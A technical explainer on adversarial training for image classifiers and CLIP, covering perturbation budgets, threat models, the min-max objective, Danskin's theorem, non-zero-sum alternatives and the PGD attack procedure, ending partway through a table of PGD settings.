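# Adversarial training of image encoders and text prompts: the min-max objective and its TRADES variant

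## Adversarial images, CLIP and the aim of the training

Adversarial training is a way of training a machine-learning model to withstand small input changes that an attacker has chosen to make it fail. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, where the problem is easy to demonstrate. Changing a photograph's pixels in the right pattern, by amounts too small to see, will often make a model mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly. An image altered this way, within a stated limit, is an adversarial example.

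CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), classifies images by comparing them with written descriptions, and it is just as easy to fool. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), Xing, Wang and colleagues tested one version of CLIP on fourteen datasets. On average, it labelled 62.03% of the original images correctly, but only 0.05% under a strong attack that changed each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range.

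### The budget

An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to an image $x$. The budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make to any one pixel value. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software divides by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets each value move up or down by at most eight of the original steps, so a value of 128 can end up anywhere from 120 to 136. The constraint is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute change in any single value. The values of the altered image $x + \delta$ must also stay between 0 and 1.

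The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker can change every value by the full $\epsilon$ at once. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers the effect on a single linear unit, which multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. Adding $\epsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtracting it wherever the weight is negative raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of values and $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight. An image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32 thumbnails in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values, so with $\epsilon$ at 8/255 the sum rises by about $96m$, compared with about $0.03m$ for changing one value alone. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work, and the attack they built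 on that conjecture fooled a wide range of models.

$\epsilon$ should be small enough that the right answer stays the same for a human viewer. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust models, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Work on CLIP tends to use 1/255, 2/255 or 4/255. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) judged perturbations at 2/255 completely imperceptible and thought that an attentive user could notice them at 4/255.

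### What the attacker knows

The budget is one part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adds the attacker's goal, which may be to cause any wrong label or a particular one. Here the goal is any wrong label, and the attacker edits pixels directly.

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute how each pixel affects the loss, while a black-box attacker can at most send in images and look at the output. White-box testing is the most common because it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measurement, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). Carlini and colleagues also cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule of cryptography that a defender should not count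 on keeping the defence secret. A model that resists white-box attackers also resists black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold.

An attacker on CLIP may know the text that the defender pairs with each class name, as well as the model's weights. In *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Guan and colleagues measured how much knowing this text helps the attacker. They fixed the text that CLIP used for classification and varied the text that the attacker used to compute the perturbation. When both sides used "a photo of a" followed by the class name, CLIP labelled 10.40% of the attacked images correctly, averaged over eleven datasets. When the attacker used a string of random letters instead, CLIP labelled 13.61% correctly. Across six texts, matching the defender's wording gave the strongest attack in five cases and came within 0.06 percentage points of the strongest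 in the sixth. A defender who tests only against attackers who don't know the text will therefore overstate the model's robustness.

The per-pixel budget excludes many changes a real attacker might make, such as rotating the picture or pasting a sticker on the object. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model "highly limited" but defend it because it is precise enough to test and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too.

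### What ordinary training minimises

A classifier with parameters $\theta$ turns an image into one score per class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to one. The results depend only on the differences between logits, since adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the results.

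Training also needs a single number for how bad a prediction is. The standard choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class $y$:

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y$$

If the model gives the right class a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105. If it gives the right class only 0.01, the loss is 4.61, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

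Ordinary training looks for the $\theta$ with the lowest expected loss over all the images the model might meet. Nobody can compute that expectation, so the training program works from samples. At each step it draws a mini-batch of $m$ labelled images, computes the average loss

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

and moves $\theta$ a short way in the direction that lowers it. Then it draws another batch. Every term in the average concerns an image exactly as it stands in the dataset. A model can bring the average close to zero and still give wrong answers for images that differ from the training images by 1/255 per pixel, which is roughly what happens in practice.

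Cross-entropy compares a prediction with a label. To compare two predictions with each other, the usual tool is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The divergence is the average over classes of the logarithm of $p/q$, weighted by $p$. It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It depends on the order of the distributions: for $p = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $q = (0.6, 0.4)$ it is 0.226, and with the two swapped it is 0.311. If $p$ is the model's prediction for a clean image and $q$ its prediction for the perturbed version, the divergence measures how far the attack moved the prediction, without needing a label. Cross-entropy is the special case in which $p$ puts all its probability on the true class.

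### How CLIP classifies an image

An ordinary classifier has a fixed list of classes built into its last layer. CLIP instead has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which output vectors, or embeddings, of the same length. OpenAI trained the pair on 400 million captioned images to give each image and its caption similar embeddings.

To classify, a user writes one short text per class, the prompt, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". The text encoder $g$ turns each prompt $t_k$ into an embedding, and the image encoder $f_\theta$ does the same for the image. CLIP then computes the cosine similarity between the image embedding and each text embedding, which is their dot product divided by their lengths. It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. A softmax over these similarities gives the class probabilities, as *Enhancing Vision-Language Few-Shot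 Adaptation with Negative Learning* (2024) writes out in full:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(f_\theta(x), g(t_k))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(\cos(f_\theta(x), g(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

The model predicts the class with the highest probability. Because the classes are given to the model only as text, it can tell dogs from cats or one aircraft type from another without further training. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

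The number $\tau$ is the temperature, and it strongly affects the probabilities. In the code that accompanies OpenAI's *CLIP*, the logits are the cosine similarities times 100, so $\tau = 0.01$. In an example from the documentation, CLIP assigns probabilities of 0.993, 0.004 and 0.003 to the labels "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat" for an image of a diagram. These probabilities imply that the similarity for "a diagram" was only about 0.055 and 0.058 higher than the other two. Without the factor of 100, the same similarities would have given probabilities of 0.346, 0.328 and 0.326.

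The temperature $\tau$ doesn't change which class has the highest probability, but it strongly affects training because it changes the probabilities, and therefore the loss and its gradients. With a thousand classes and $\tau = 1$, the correct class could get a probability of at most about 0.7%, even if its similarity were 1 and every other similarity were −1. Some papers, including that of Li and colleagues, leave $\tau$ out of the printed formula for simplicity, so anyone who builds a loss from such a formula has to put it back.

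### Where the defender can act

A defender can change two parts of CLIP's rule. One is $\theta$, the weights of the image encoder, which the defender can train further so that perturbed images land near the right text. The other is the prompt $t_k$. With both encoders frozen, the defender can replace words such as "a photo of a" with vectors learned in training. Wording alone makes some difference to robustness, even though it leaves the fragile part of the model untouched. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, 8.53% of CLIP's answers stayed correct under attack when the class name followed random letters, and 10.55% when it followed "this is a photo of a", in each case against the most damaging of the six attack texts. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) lists both routes among current defences for CLIP, alongside methods that leave the training unchanged and try to undo the perturbation when an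 image arrives.

The two routes also differ in whether other systems can use the result. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which answer questions about pictures, reuse CLIP's image encoder, and Schlarmann and colleagues showed that a hardened encoder can replace it without retraining the rest of the system. These systems cannot use a trained prompt in the same way, because it is an input to CLIP's text encoder, which they do not include.

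In adversarial training of CLIP, the prompt is a parameter that the defender trains, fixes and then uses for every image. The attacker changes the image but cannot alter the prompt, even when the attacker knows it, as in a white-box threat model. "Adversarial prompt tuning" therefore means tuning a prompt to resist adversarial images. Readers who know prompts from chatbots, where the user types the prompt and an attack can arrive through it, may wrongly take the term to mean writing malicious prompts.

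### Two accuracies

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is, ideally, the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Croce and colleagues point out that computing this exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and count the images still classified correctly. The result means almost nothing unless the attack and budget are named. It is only an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more errors, and the bound can be very loose. Xing and colleagues tested TGA-ZSR, a published defence for CLIP, at a budget of 1/255. It kept 37.93% of images correct under PGD, the standard gradient-based attack, but only 0.07% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of stronger attacks.

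Clean accuracy and robust accuracy are each of little use without the other. Undefended CLIP does very well on clean images but not under attack. A model that answers "dog" to everything is perfectly stable under attack, but on ten equally common classes it scores 10% on both measures. Useful models lie in between, and greater robustness usually comes with lower clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports averages of 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy among 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. The most robust of them reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust. Bunzel argues that papers should also report the clean accuracy of an ordinary model, since without it readers cannot tell how much clean accuracy was lost in gaining robustness. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier scores 99.5%.

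Whether the added robustness justifies the loss of clean accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. Carlini and colleagues note that any such loss may be unacceptable where attacks are rare and errors under attack do little harm. Suppose the ordinary classifier gets every attacked input wrong and all errors are equally harmful. By a rough calculation from Bunzel's figures, the most robust model then makes fewer errors overall only if attacks account for more than about 7% of its inputs. The threshold is much lower where a single successful attack does serious damage.

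The precursor of today's methods is the one-step training of Goodfellow and colleagues. They moved every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raised the loss, then trained on the average of the clean and perturbed losses. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this reduced error under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) later treated the single step as a crude solution to a min-max problem, in which training minimises the worst loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause.

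## Writing the objective: worst-case loss averaged over a batch

Mądry and colleagues wrote the min-max problem as

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of labelled images the model might receive, $L$ is the loss (cross-entropy in standard adversarial training), and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the threat model allows, in this case those within the per-pixel budget.

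For each image and its label, the inner maximisation finds the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. The expectation averages these highest losses over all images, and the outer minimisation finds the parameters that make this average as small as possible.

The maximum is inside the expectation, so the attacker can choose a different perturbation for every image. It is also inside the minimum, so the attacker chooses after the defender has fixed $\theta$ and with full knowledge of it, which is the white-box assumption. Mądry and colleagues call this a saddle-point problem and trace such formulations back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on decisions under worst-case risk from the 1930s. The problem is also a zero-sum game, since the attacker tries to raise the same loss that the defender tries to lower.

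A small enough $\rho$ would guarantee robustness. If a perturbation makes the model mislabel an image, some wrong class has at least as much probability as the right one, so $p_y$ is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least $\log 2$, or 0.693. Each image that the attacker can fool adds at least 0.693 to the summed loss, so the share of such images is at most $\rho/0.693$. With a $\rho$ of 0.07, no attacker within the budget could fool the model on more than about 10% of images. But this bound holds only if $\rho$ is computed from the true maximum loss on each image, and a practical attack may not find that maximum.

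### From all images to one batch

As in ordinary training, an average over $n$ labelled images replaces the expectation over $\mathcal{D}$. Let $\phi_i(\theta)$ be the worst-case loss on image $i$:

$$\phi_i(\theta) = \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i), \qquad \hat\rho(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i(\theta)$$

Even $\hat\rho$ is expensive, because evaluating it once means attacking every image in the training set. The program therefore draws a random mini-batch $B$ of $m$ images and works with

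$$\hat\rho_B(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in B}\phi_i(\theta)$$

This is an average within one batch, and it will usually differ from $\hat\rho$. A batch of unusually difficult images gives a higher value, for instance. But if every image is equally likely to be drawn, each one lands in the batch with probability $m/n$, so the average over all possible batches is

$$\mathbb{E}_B\big[\hat\rho_B(\theta)\big] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{m}{n}\,\phi_i(\theta) = \hat\rho(\theta)$$

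The same calculation works for the gradients wherever they exist. Even a batch of one image gives the right gradient on average, and larger batches reduce the noise.

The identity holds for a fixed $\theta$. Each update changes the model and with it every $\phi_i$, so the program has to search for new perturbations at each step. The identity also does not bound the gap between $\hat\rho$ and $\rho$. A model can do well against attacks on its training images and much worse against attacks on new ones.

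Li and colleagues state the objective for training a text prompt in a more compact way:

$$\arg\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{i\in B}\, L(x_i+\delta_i, t, y_i; \theta_v, \theta_t)$$

The prompt $t$ contains the trainable context vectors, while $\theta_v$ and $\theta_t$ are the frozen weights of the image and text encoders. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{i\in B}$ is the average over the batch, $\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in B}$. As written, the formula defines the prompt that best fits one batch, but in practice the program takes a single gradient step on each batch before drawing another. Over many steps, it therefore optimizes the average loss over the whole training set.

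The formula has no maximum in it. Li and colleagues put that in a separate step, which by default sets $\delta_i$ to the perturbation that maximises the same loss under the current prompt. Substituting it gives

$$\min_t \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in B}\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x_i+\delta_i, t, y_i; \theta_v, \theta_t)$$

which is Mądry and colleagues' objective on a batch, with $t$ in place of $\theta$. The compact formula would look exactly the same if the perturbations came from an attack on some other text. But they would then no longer be the worst case for the prompt in training, and the problem would not be a min-max problem at all.

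### A two-point example

A logistic classifier with two weights is small enough to check by hand. This example uses $w = (2, -1)$, labels $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and a budget of $\epsilon = 0.1$. The margin is $u = y\,(w\cdot x)$, which is positive when the model classifies $x$ correctly. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-u})$, which is cross-entropy for two classes.

As with the linear unit of Goodfellow and colleagues, the attacker lowers the margin most by changing every value by the full $\epsilon$, in the direction set by the sign of its weight. The margin falls by $\epsilon(|w_1|+|w_2|) = 0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$.

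| Input | Label | Margin | Loss | Worst input | Worst margin | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | 2.0 | 0.127 | (0.9, 0.1) | 1.7 | 0.168 |
| (0.2, 0.3) | −1 | −0.1 | 0.744 | (0.3, 0.2) | −0.4 | 0.913 |
| Mean | | | 0.436 | | | 0.540 |

The worst-case mean loss is 0.540, against 0.436 on the clean inputs. The attack changes no prediction here, because the model still classifies the first input correctly and already misclassified the second. Adversarial training would still aim to lower the 0.540. With batches of one, the loss would be 0.168 half the time and 0.913 the other half, which average to the same 0.540.

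The two perturbations point in opposite directions, $(-0.1, +0.1)$ for the first input and $(+0.1, -0.1)$ for the second. An attacker who had to use the same perturbation for both inputs would do worse, reaching a mean loss of at most 0.504 even if values could fall outside the range 0 to 1.

### When the maximum splits image by image

In principle the attacker on a batch chooses all $m$ perturbations together, to make the average loss as high as possible. In the example it was enough to attack each input by itself. That works whenever the loss is a sum of terms, each of which depends on only one image's perturbation, and each image has its own budget:

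$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_m}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{\delta_i} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

The left side can't exceed the right, because no term can exceed its own maximum, and the attacker reaches the right side by giving each image its worst perturbation. Cross-entropy with a fixed list of classes satisfies the condition, and Xing and colleagues note that the usual methods for CLIP build each adversarial image independently of the rest of the batch.

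If all images must share one adversarial choice, the maximum no longer splits into a separate maximum for each image, and the objective becomes the worst case of the average loss. *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (2026) includes a training problem of this kind on MNIST. The adversary picks one of ten candidates and applies it to every sample, so the model minimises the largest of ten average losses. This is a valid objective, but the attack is easier to defend against, since an attacker who chooses separately for each image can always do at least as well.

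**Contrastive losses.** Some losses compare the images in a batch with each other. CLIP's original training loss is one of them. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between image $i$ and text $j$ in a batch of $m$ matching pairs. The loss is

$$-\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first logarithm measures how well image $i$ matches its own text compared with all the texts, and depends only on the perturbation of image $i$. The second measures how well text $i$ matches its own image compared with all the images, so its denominator contains every perturbation in the batch. An attacker can raise the second term by moving image $i$ away from text $i$ or by moving another image towards text $i$. Xing and colleagues therefore optimise all the perturbations jointly when they train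 CLIP's image encoder with this loss.

Ho and Vasconcelos (2020) encountered the same coupling in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples*, where they trained on unlabelled images to get better image features rather than robustness. Their loss treats each image in the batch as its own class, so perturbing one image changes the classifier applied to all the others.

With such a loss, the objective depends on the batch. If all similarities are equal, the loss above is $\log m$, which is 0.69 for a batch of two and 5.55 for a batch of 256. Averaging over random batches of 256 gives the objective for that batch size and does not estimate any sum over images that is independent of the batch.

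**Batch normalisation.** Cross-entropy can also lose the property if the network mixes the images, as it does with batch normalisation in training mode. This layer rescales the network's internal values using a mean and a variance computed from the current batch, so perturbing one image slightly changes the outputs for all the others. In evaluation mode the layer uses stored averages instead, so each image's output depends on that image alone.

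Implementations differ on whether the model is in training or evaluation mode during the attack. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Mądry and colleagues used training mode and the original TRADES code used evaluation mode. In its comparison on six CIFAR-10 architectures, evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.89 to 1.91 percentage points, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack changed by between −0.34 and +0.24 points. Pang and colleagues recommend evaluation mode because, in training mode, a multi-step attack also feeds its intermediate images into the stored averages that the model will use at test time.

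So the coupling seems to matter little for robustness, at least in that setting, but the make-up of the batch can still matter. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), which extended adversarial training to ImageNet, reports that putting clean and adversarial images in the same batch was important when using batch normalisation. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) found that under adversarial training, the batch variances of some channels did not converge to the stored variances. Such a network computes a somewhat different function at test time than it did during training.

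CLIP users can often ignore the issue because the vision-transformer versions of its image encoder use layer normalisation, which handles one image at a time. The choice of mode does matter for the ResNet versions, which use batch normalisation.

### Why training uses the gradient at the perturbed image

Updating $\theta$ requires the gradient of the worst-case loss $\phi_i$. This loss depends on $\theta$ both directly and through the perturbation, since a different model has a different worst perturbation. Standard adversarial training leaves out the second dependence. It finds a perturbation $\delta^*$, treats it as a constant, and computes $\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$, as if $x+\delta^*$ were an ordinary training image.

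The justification is Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s. It assumes that $\mathcal{S}$ is compact (closed and bounded, for sets of images), that the loss is differentiable in $\theta$ for every $\delta$, and that this gradient is continuous in $\theta$ and $\delta$ together. Let $\mathcal{S}^*(\theta)$ be the set of all perturbations that reach the maximum. The slope of the worst-case loss $\phi$ in a direction $h$ is then

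$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}^*(\theta)} h^\top\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

If only one perturbation $\delta^*$ reaches the maximum, $\phi$ is differentiable and its gradient is $\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$. Intuitively, a small change in $\theta$ may shift the worst perturbation slightly, but $\delta^*$ already maximizes the loss, so this shift has no first-order effect on it. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states the result for a whole training set, where the gradient of the sum of maxima is the sum of the gradients, each taken at its own image's worst perturbation.

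In the two-point example, the worst perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights, so a small update doesn't change it. The gradient averaged over the two perturbed inputs is $(0.020, 0.052)$, compared with $(-0.007, 0.079)$ on the clean inputs. Training moves against the gradient, so adversarial training lowers the first weight, while ordinary training would raise it. One adversarial step with a learning rate of 1 gives $w = (1.980, -1.052)$ and lowers the worst-case mean loss from 0.540 to 0.537.

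The pixel budget satisfies the compactness assumption, but other assumptions fail in practice, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. Common components such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, have kinks where the gradient jumps. The search for the perturbation, usually PGD, also finds only a local maximum of the loss, which may not be the highest in the set.

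Their answer to the first problem is that the kinks occupy a negligible part of the space, so training will practically never reach one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a more general form of the theorem that covers non-smooth losses, though it still needs at least one truly optimal perturbation.

The second problem is harder. Mądry and colleagues point out that a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller set around it, so the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that set. This is correct, but it guarantees progress only against that attacker, and the worst perturbation in the full set may lie outside the smaller one. A poor perturbation can even stop training. Suppose the loss is $\theta\delta$, with $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and $\theta = 1$. The worst choice is $\delta = 1$, where the gradient in $\theta$ is 1. An attack that stopped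 at $\delta = 0$ would give a gradient of zero, so $\theta$ would not change.

The main support for the method is therefore empirical. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Ties for the worst perturbation

Mądry and colleagues also stated a corollary that claims more than the theorem proves. It says that the negative gradient at any maximiser, if it isn't zero, is a descent direction, meaning that a small enough step along it lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) shows with a counterexample that this can be false when several perturbations tie for the maximum.

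The proof by Mądry and colleagues has a gap. They set the direction $h$ to the positive gradient and showed that the worst-case loss rises in that direction. For a smooth function, this would imply that the loss falls in the opposite direction, but a function with a kink can rise in both.

Cevher, one of Latorre's co-authors, uses the loss $\theta\delta$ again to show this in the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. The worst-case loss over $\delta$ is $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$ every $\delta$ gives a loss of zero, so any of them can be chosen as the worst case. Choosing $\delta = 1$ gives a gradient of 1, and a descent step of any size then takes $\theta$ below zero, which increases $|\theta|$.

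At that point no direction would have helped, since $\theta = 0$ is already the minimum. With two parameters, the error can occur even when some direction would lower the worst-case loss. Suppose that two perturbations tie and that their gradients are $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$. A step of $t(-1, -2)$, along the first negative gradient, lowers the first loss by $5t$ but raises the second by $3t$, so the worst case goes up. A step of $t(-1, 0)$ lowers both by $t$, but finding that direction requires both gradients.

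Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), a method for finding such directions. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), DDi collects several adversarial examples for each image and searches for the best weighted combination of their gradients. In the example above, equal weights give $(1, 0)$, and a step against this gradient lowers both losses.

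How much this matters depends on how often ties occur. Cevher's slides show that attacks from different starting points end at clearly different perturbations with similar, high losses. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same pattern. If the losses are only similar and one perturbation is the unique maximum, the theorem still guarantees that a small enough step lowers the worst-case loss. But near-ties can cause the same trouble in practice, because training takes steps of a fixed size, and a step that lowers the loss at one perturbation can raise it at another that was almost as bad.

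A step that raises the loss need not ruin training either. In convex problems, where the loss surface is bowl-shaped, the gradient at any one of the tied perturbations is a valid subgradient, and *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) builds its algorithms on this fact. Subgradient methods can converge even when some steps raise the loss, provided the step size shrinks suitably. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so this only suggests that the flaw may be tolerable.

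On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi raised robustness faster than PGD training in the early stages and was more stable. But they also found that PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, which most people use, and they say that current theory cannot explain why. The corollary is wrong, but nobody has shown that correcting it produces a more robust model in the usual setting.

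### Whether attacker and defender should share a loss

In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) object to the objective itself. The attacker's real goal is to cause errors, and the defender's is to reduce them. Because an error count jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful gradient, Mądry and colleagues replace it with cross-entropy for both players. Robey and colleagues accept this for the defender, since cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error up to a constant factor, and lowering it therefore limits the error. They object to using it for the attacker, who may raise the bound without causing an error.

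Their example has many classes. Suppose there are ten, and one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The model is still right, and the cross-entropy loss is 2.21. A second perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. The model is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first perturbation and misses the adversarial example.

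Robey and colleagues have the attacker maximise a margin instead, the logit of a wrong class minus the logit of the correct one:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;\max_{j\neq y}\;\big[z_j(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\big]$$

If the result is positive, the perturbation causes an error, and if it is zero or negative, no allowed perturbation pushes a wrong class ahead of the correct one. In the example, the first perturbation scores −0.10 and the second +0.04, so the attacker now picks the second, which causes an error. The defender still minimises cross-entropy on the perturbed images, so the two players optimise different quantities and the game is no longer zero-sum. With only two classes, cross-entropy rises exactly when the margin falls, so the logistic example above would give the same result with either attack objective.

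Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, reach a similar conclusion for two-layer networks. Their attacker maximises a lower bound on the error, which lets them prove that the inner search converges. No such proof is known for the usual attack on deep networks.

If the inner maximum is exact, the worst-case cross-entropy still bounds the share of images that an attacker can fool, by the $\rho/0.693$ argument above. Robey and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that the shared loss voids all guarantees on robustness. But the bound is not useful when the loss is far from zero, as it is on CIFAR-10, and the perturbation with the highest loss is not always the one most likely to cause an error.

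Their method searches separately for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. They compared it with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18, a budget of 8/255 and ten attack steps for each method. Standard adversarial training showed robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks and then declines as training continues. Its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 46.74% at the best checkpoint to 39.90% at the last, while the new method's fell only from 45.67% to 45.39%. Under APGD, a stronger attack, the best checkpoints were nearly equal, at 44.36% for standard adversarial training and 44.32% for the new method. The new method had higher clean accuracy, 85.37% against 83.71%.

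The main benefit is therefore protection against overfitting, and a defender can get much of that protection by keeping the best checkpoint instead of the last. The method also takes a lot of computation, with nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet if it checks every wrong class.

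## Finding the worst perturbation for each image

Whichever loss is used, the attacker looks for the perturbation that raises it most. Finding this perturbation exactly is NP-hard for deep networks, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion note in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), so training uses an approximate search. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite its name, PGD increases the loss here, which is the same as descending on the negative of the loss.

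### The procedure

PGD needs an image $x$ with its label $y$, a budget $\epsilon$, a step size $\alpha$ and a number of steps $K$. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout.

1. Draw every entry of $\delta$ at random between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
2. Run $x+\delta$ through the model, compute the loss and backpropagate to the pixels. This gives the gradient $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$.
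3. Add $\alpha$ to each entry of $\delta$ where the gradient is positive, and subtract $\alpha$ where it is negative.
4. Project $\delta$ back to the budget by setting any entry above $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$ and any entry below $-\epsilon$ to $-\epsilon$.
5. Clip $x+\delta$ to the range 0 to 1, so that it remains a valid image.
6. Go back to step 2 until $K$ steps are complete.

Suppose the budget is 8 and the step size is 2, on the 0–255 scale. If a pixel value has a perturbation of +7 and a positive gradient, the step raises the perturbation to +9, and the projection brings it back to +8. For a pixel value that was 252 in the original image, the perturbation can't exceed +3, because clipping limits the value to 255.

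The training program runs this search on all images in the mini-batch in parallel, then updates $\theta$ using the results. Mądry and colleagues run only one search per image in each epoch (one pass through the training set), with a new random start each time.

### Why the step uses only the sign

For a small enough change, the loss is roughly linear:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\delta_i$$

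The sum has the same form as the linear unit of Goodfellow and colleagues, with the gradient in place of the weights. Since each $\delta_i$ has its own limit, the attacker again does best by changing every value by the full $\epsilon$, in the direction given by the sign of $g_i$. This raises the loss by $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. The size of $g_i$ affects only how much the attacker gains from changing that value.

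For example, if the gradient is $(3, -1, 0.1)$, the sign step gains $4.1\epsilon$. A step along the gradient, scaled so that its largest entry is $\epsilon$, gains only about $3.34\epsilon$, because it changes the second and third pixels by much less than $\epsilon$. If the threat model limited the Euclidean length of $\delta$ instead, the gradient would be the best direction.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single full-size step from the clean image, $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$. It finds the exact maximum if the signs of the gradient's entries stay constant throughout the budget. They do for a linear loss, whose gradient is constant, and also in the two-point example, although the logistic loss is curved. With three or more classes, the signs can change even for a linear classifier, because the gradient mixes the classes' weights according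 to their current probabilities.

In a deep network the signs can change as the image moves, and for this reason PGD recomputes the gradient after every step.

### How many steps, and how large

The ratio $r = K\alpha/\epsilon$ of total travel to budget limits how far a search can move each value across its allowed range. This range is $2\epsilon$ wide, so a search with $r = 2$ can move a value from one edge to the other if the gradient keeps the same sign. With $r < 2$ and a uniformly random start, a value can reach a given edge from only a fraction $r/2$ of starting points.

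The first row is a rule that Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa give as the usual choice in *Defense That Attacks* (2025). The two middle rows for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are the training settings of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES and APT, the prompt-tuning method of Li and colleagues, use their own settings.

| Setting | Steps | Step size | Budget | Travel ÷ budget | Starts that can reach a given edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
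| $\epsilon/K$ rule | $K$ | $\epsilon/K$ | $\epsilon$ | 1 | 50% |
| MNIST | 40 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 1.33 | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 1.75 | 87.5% |
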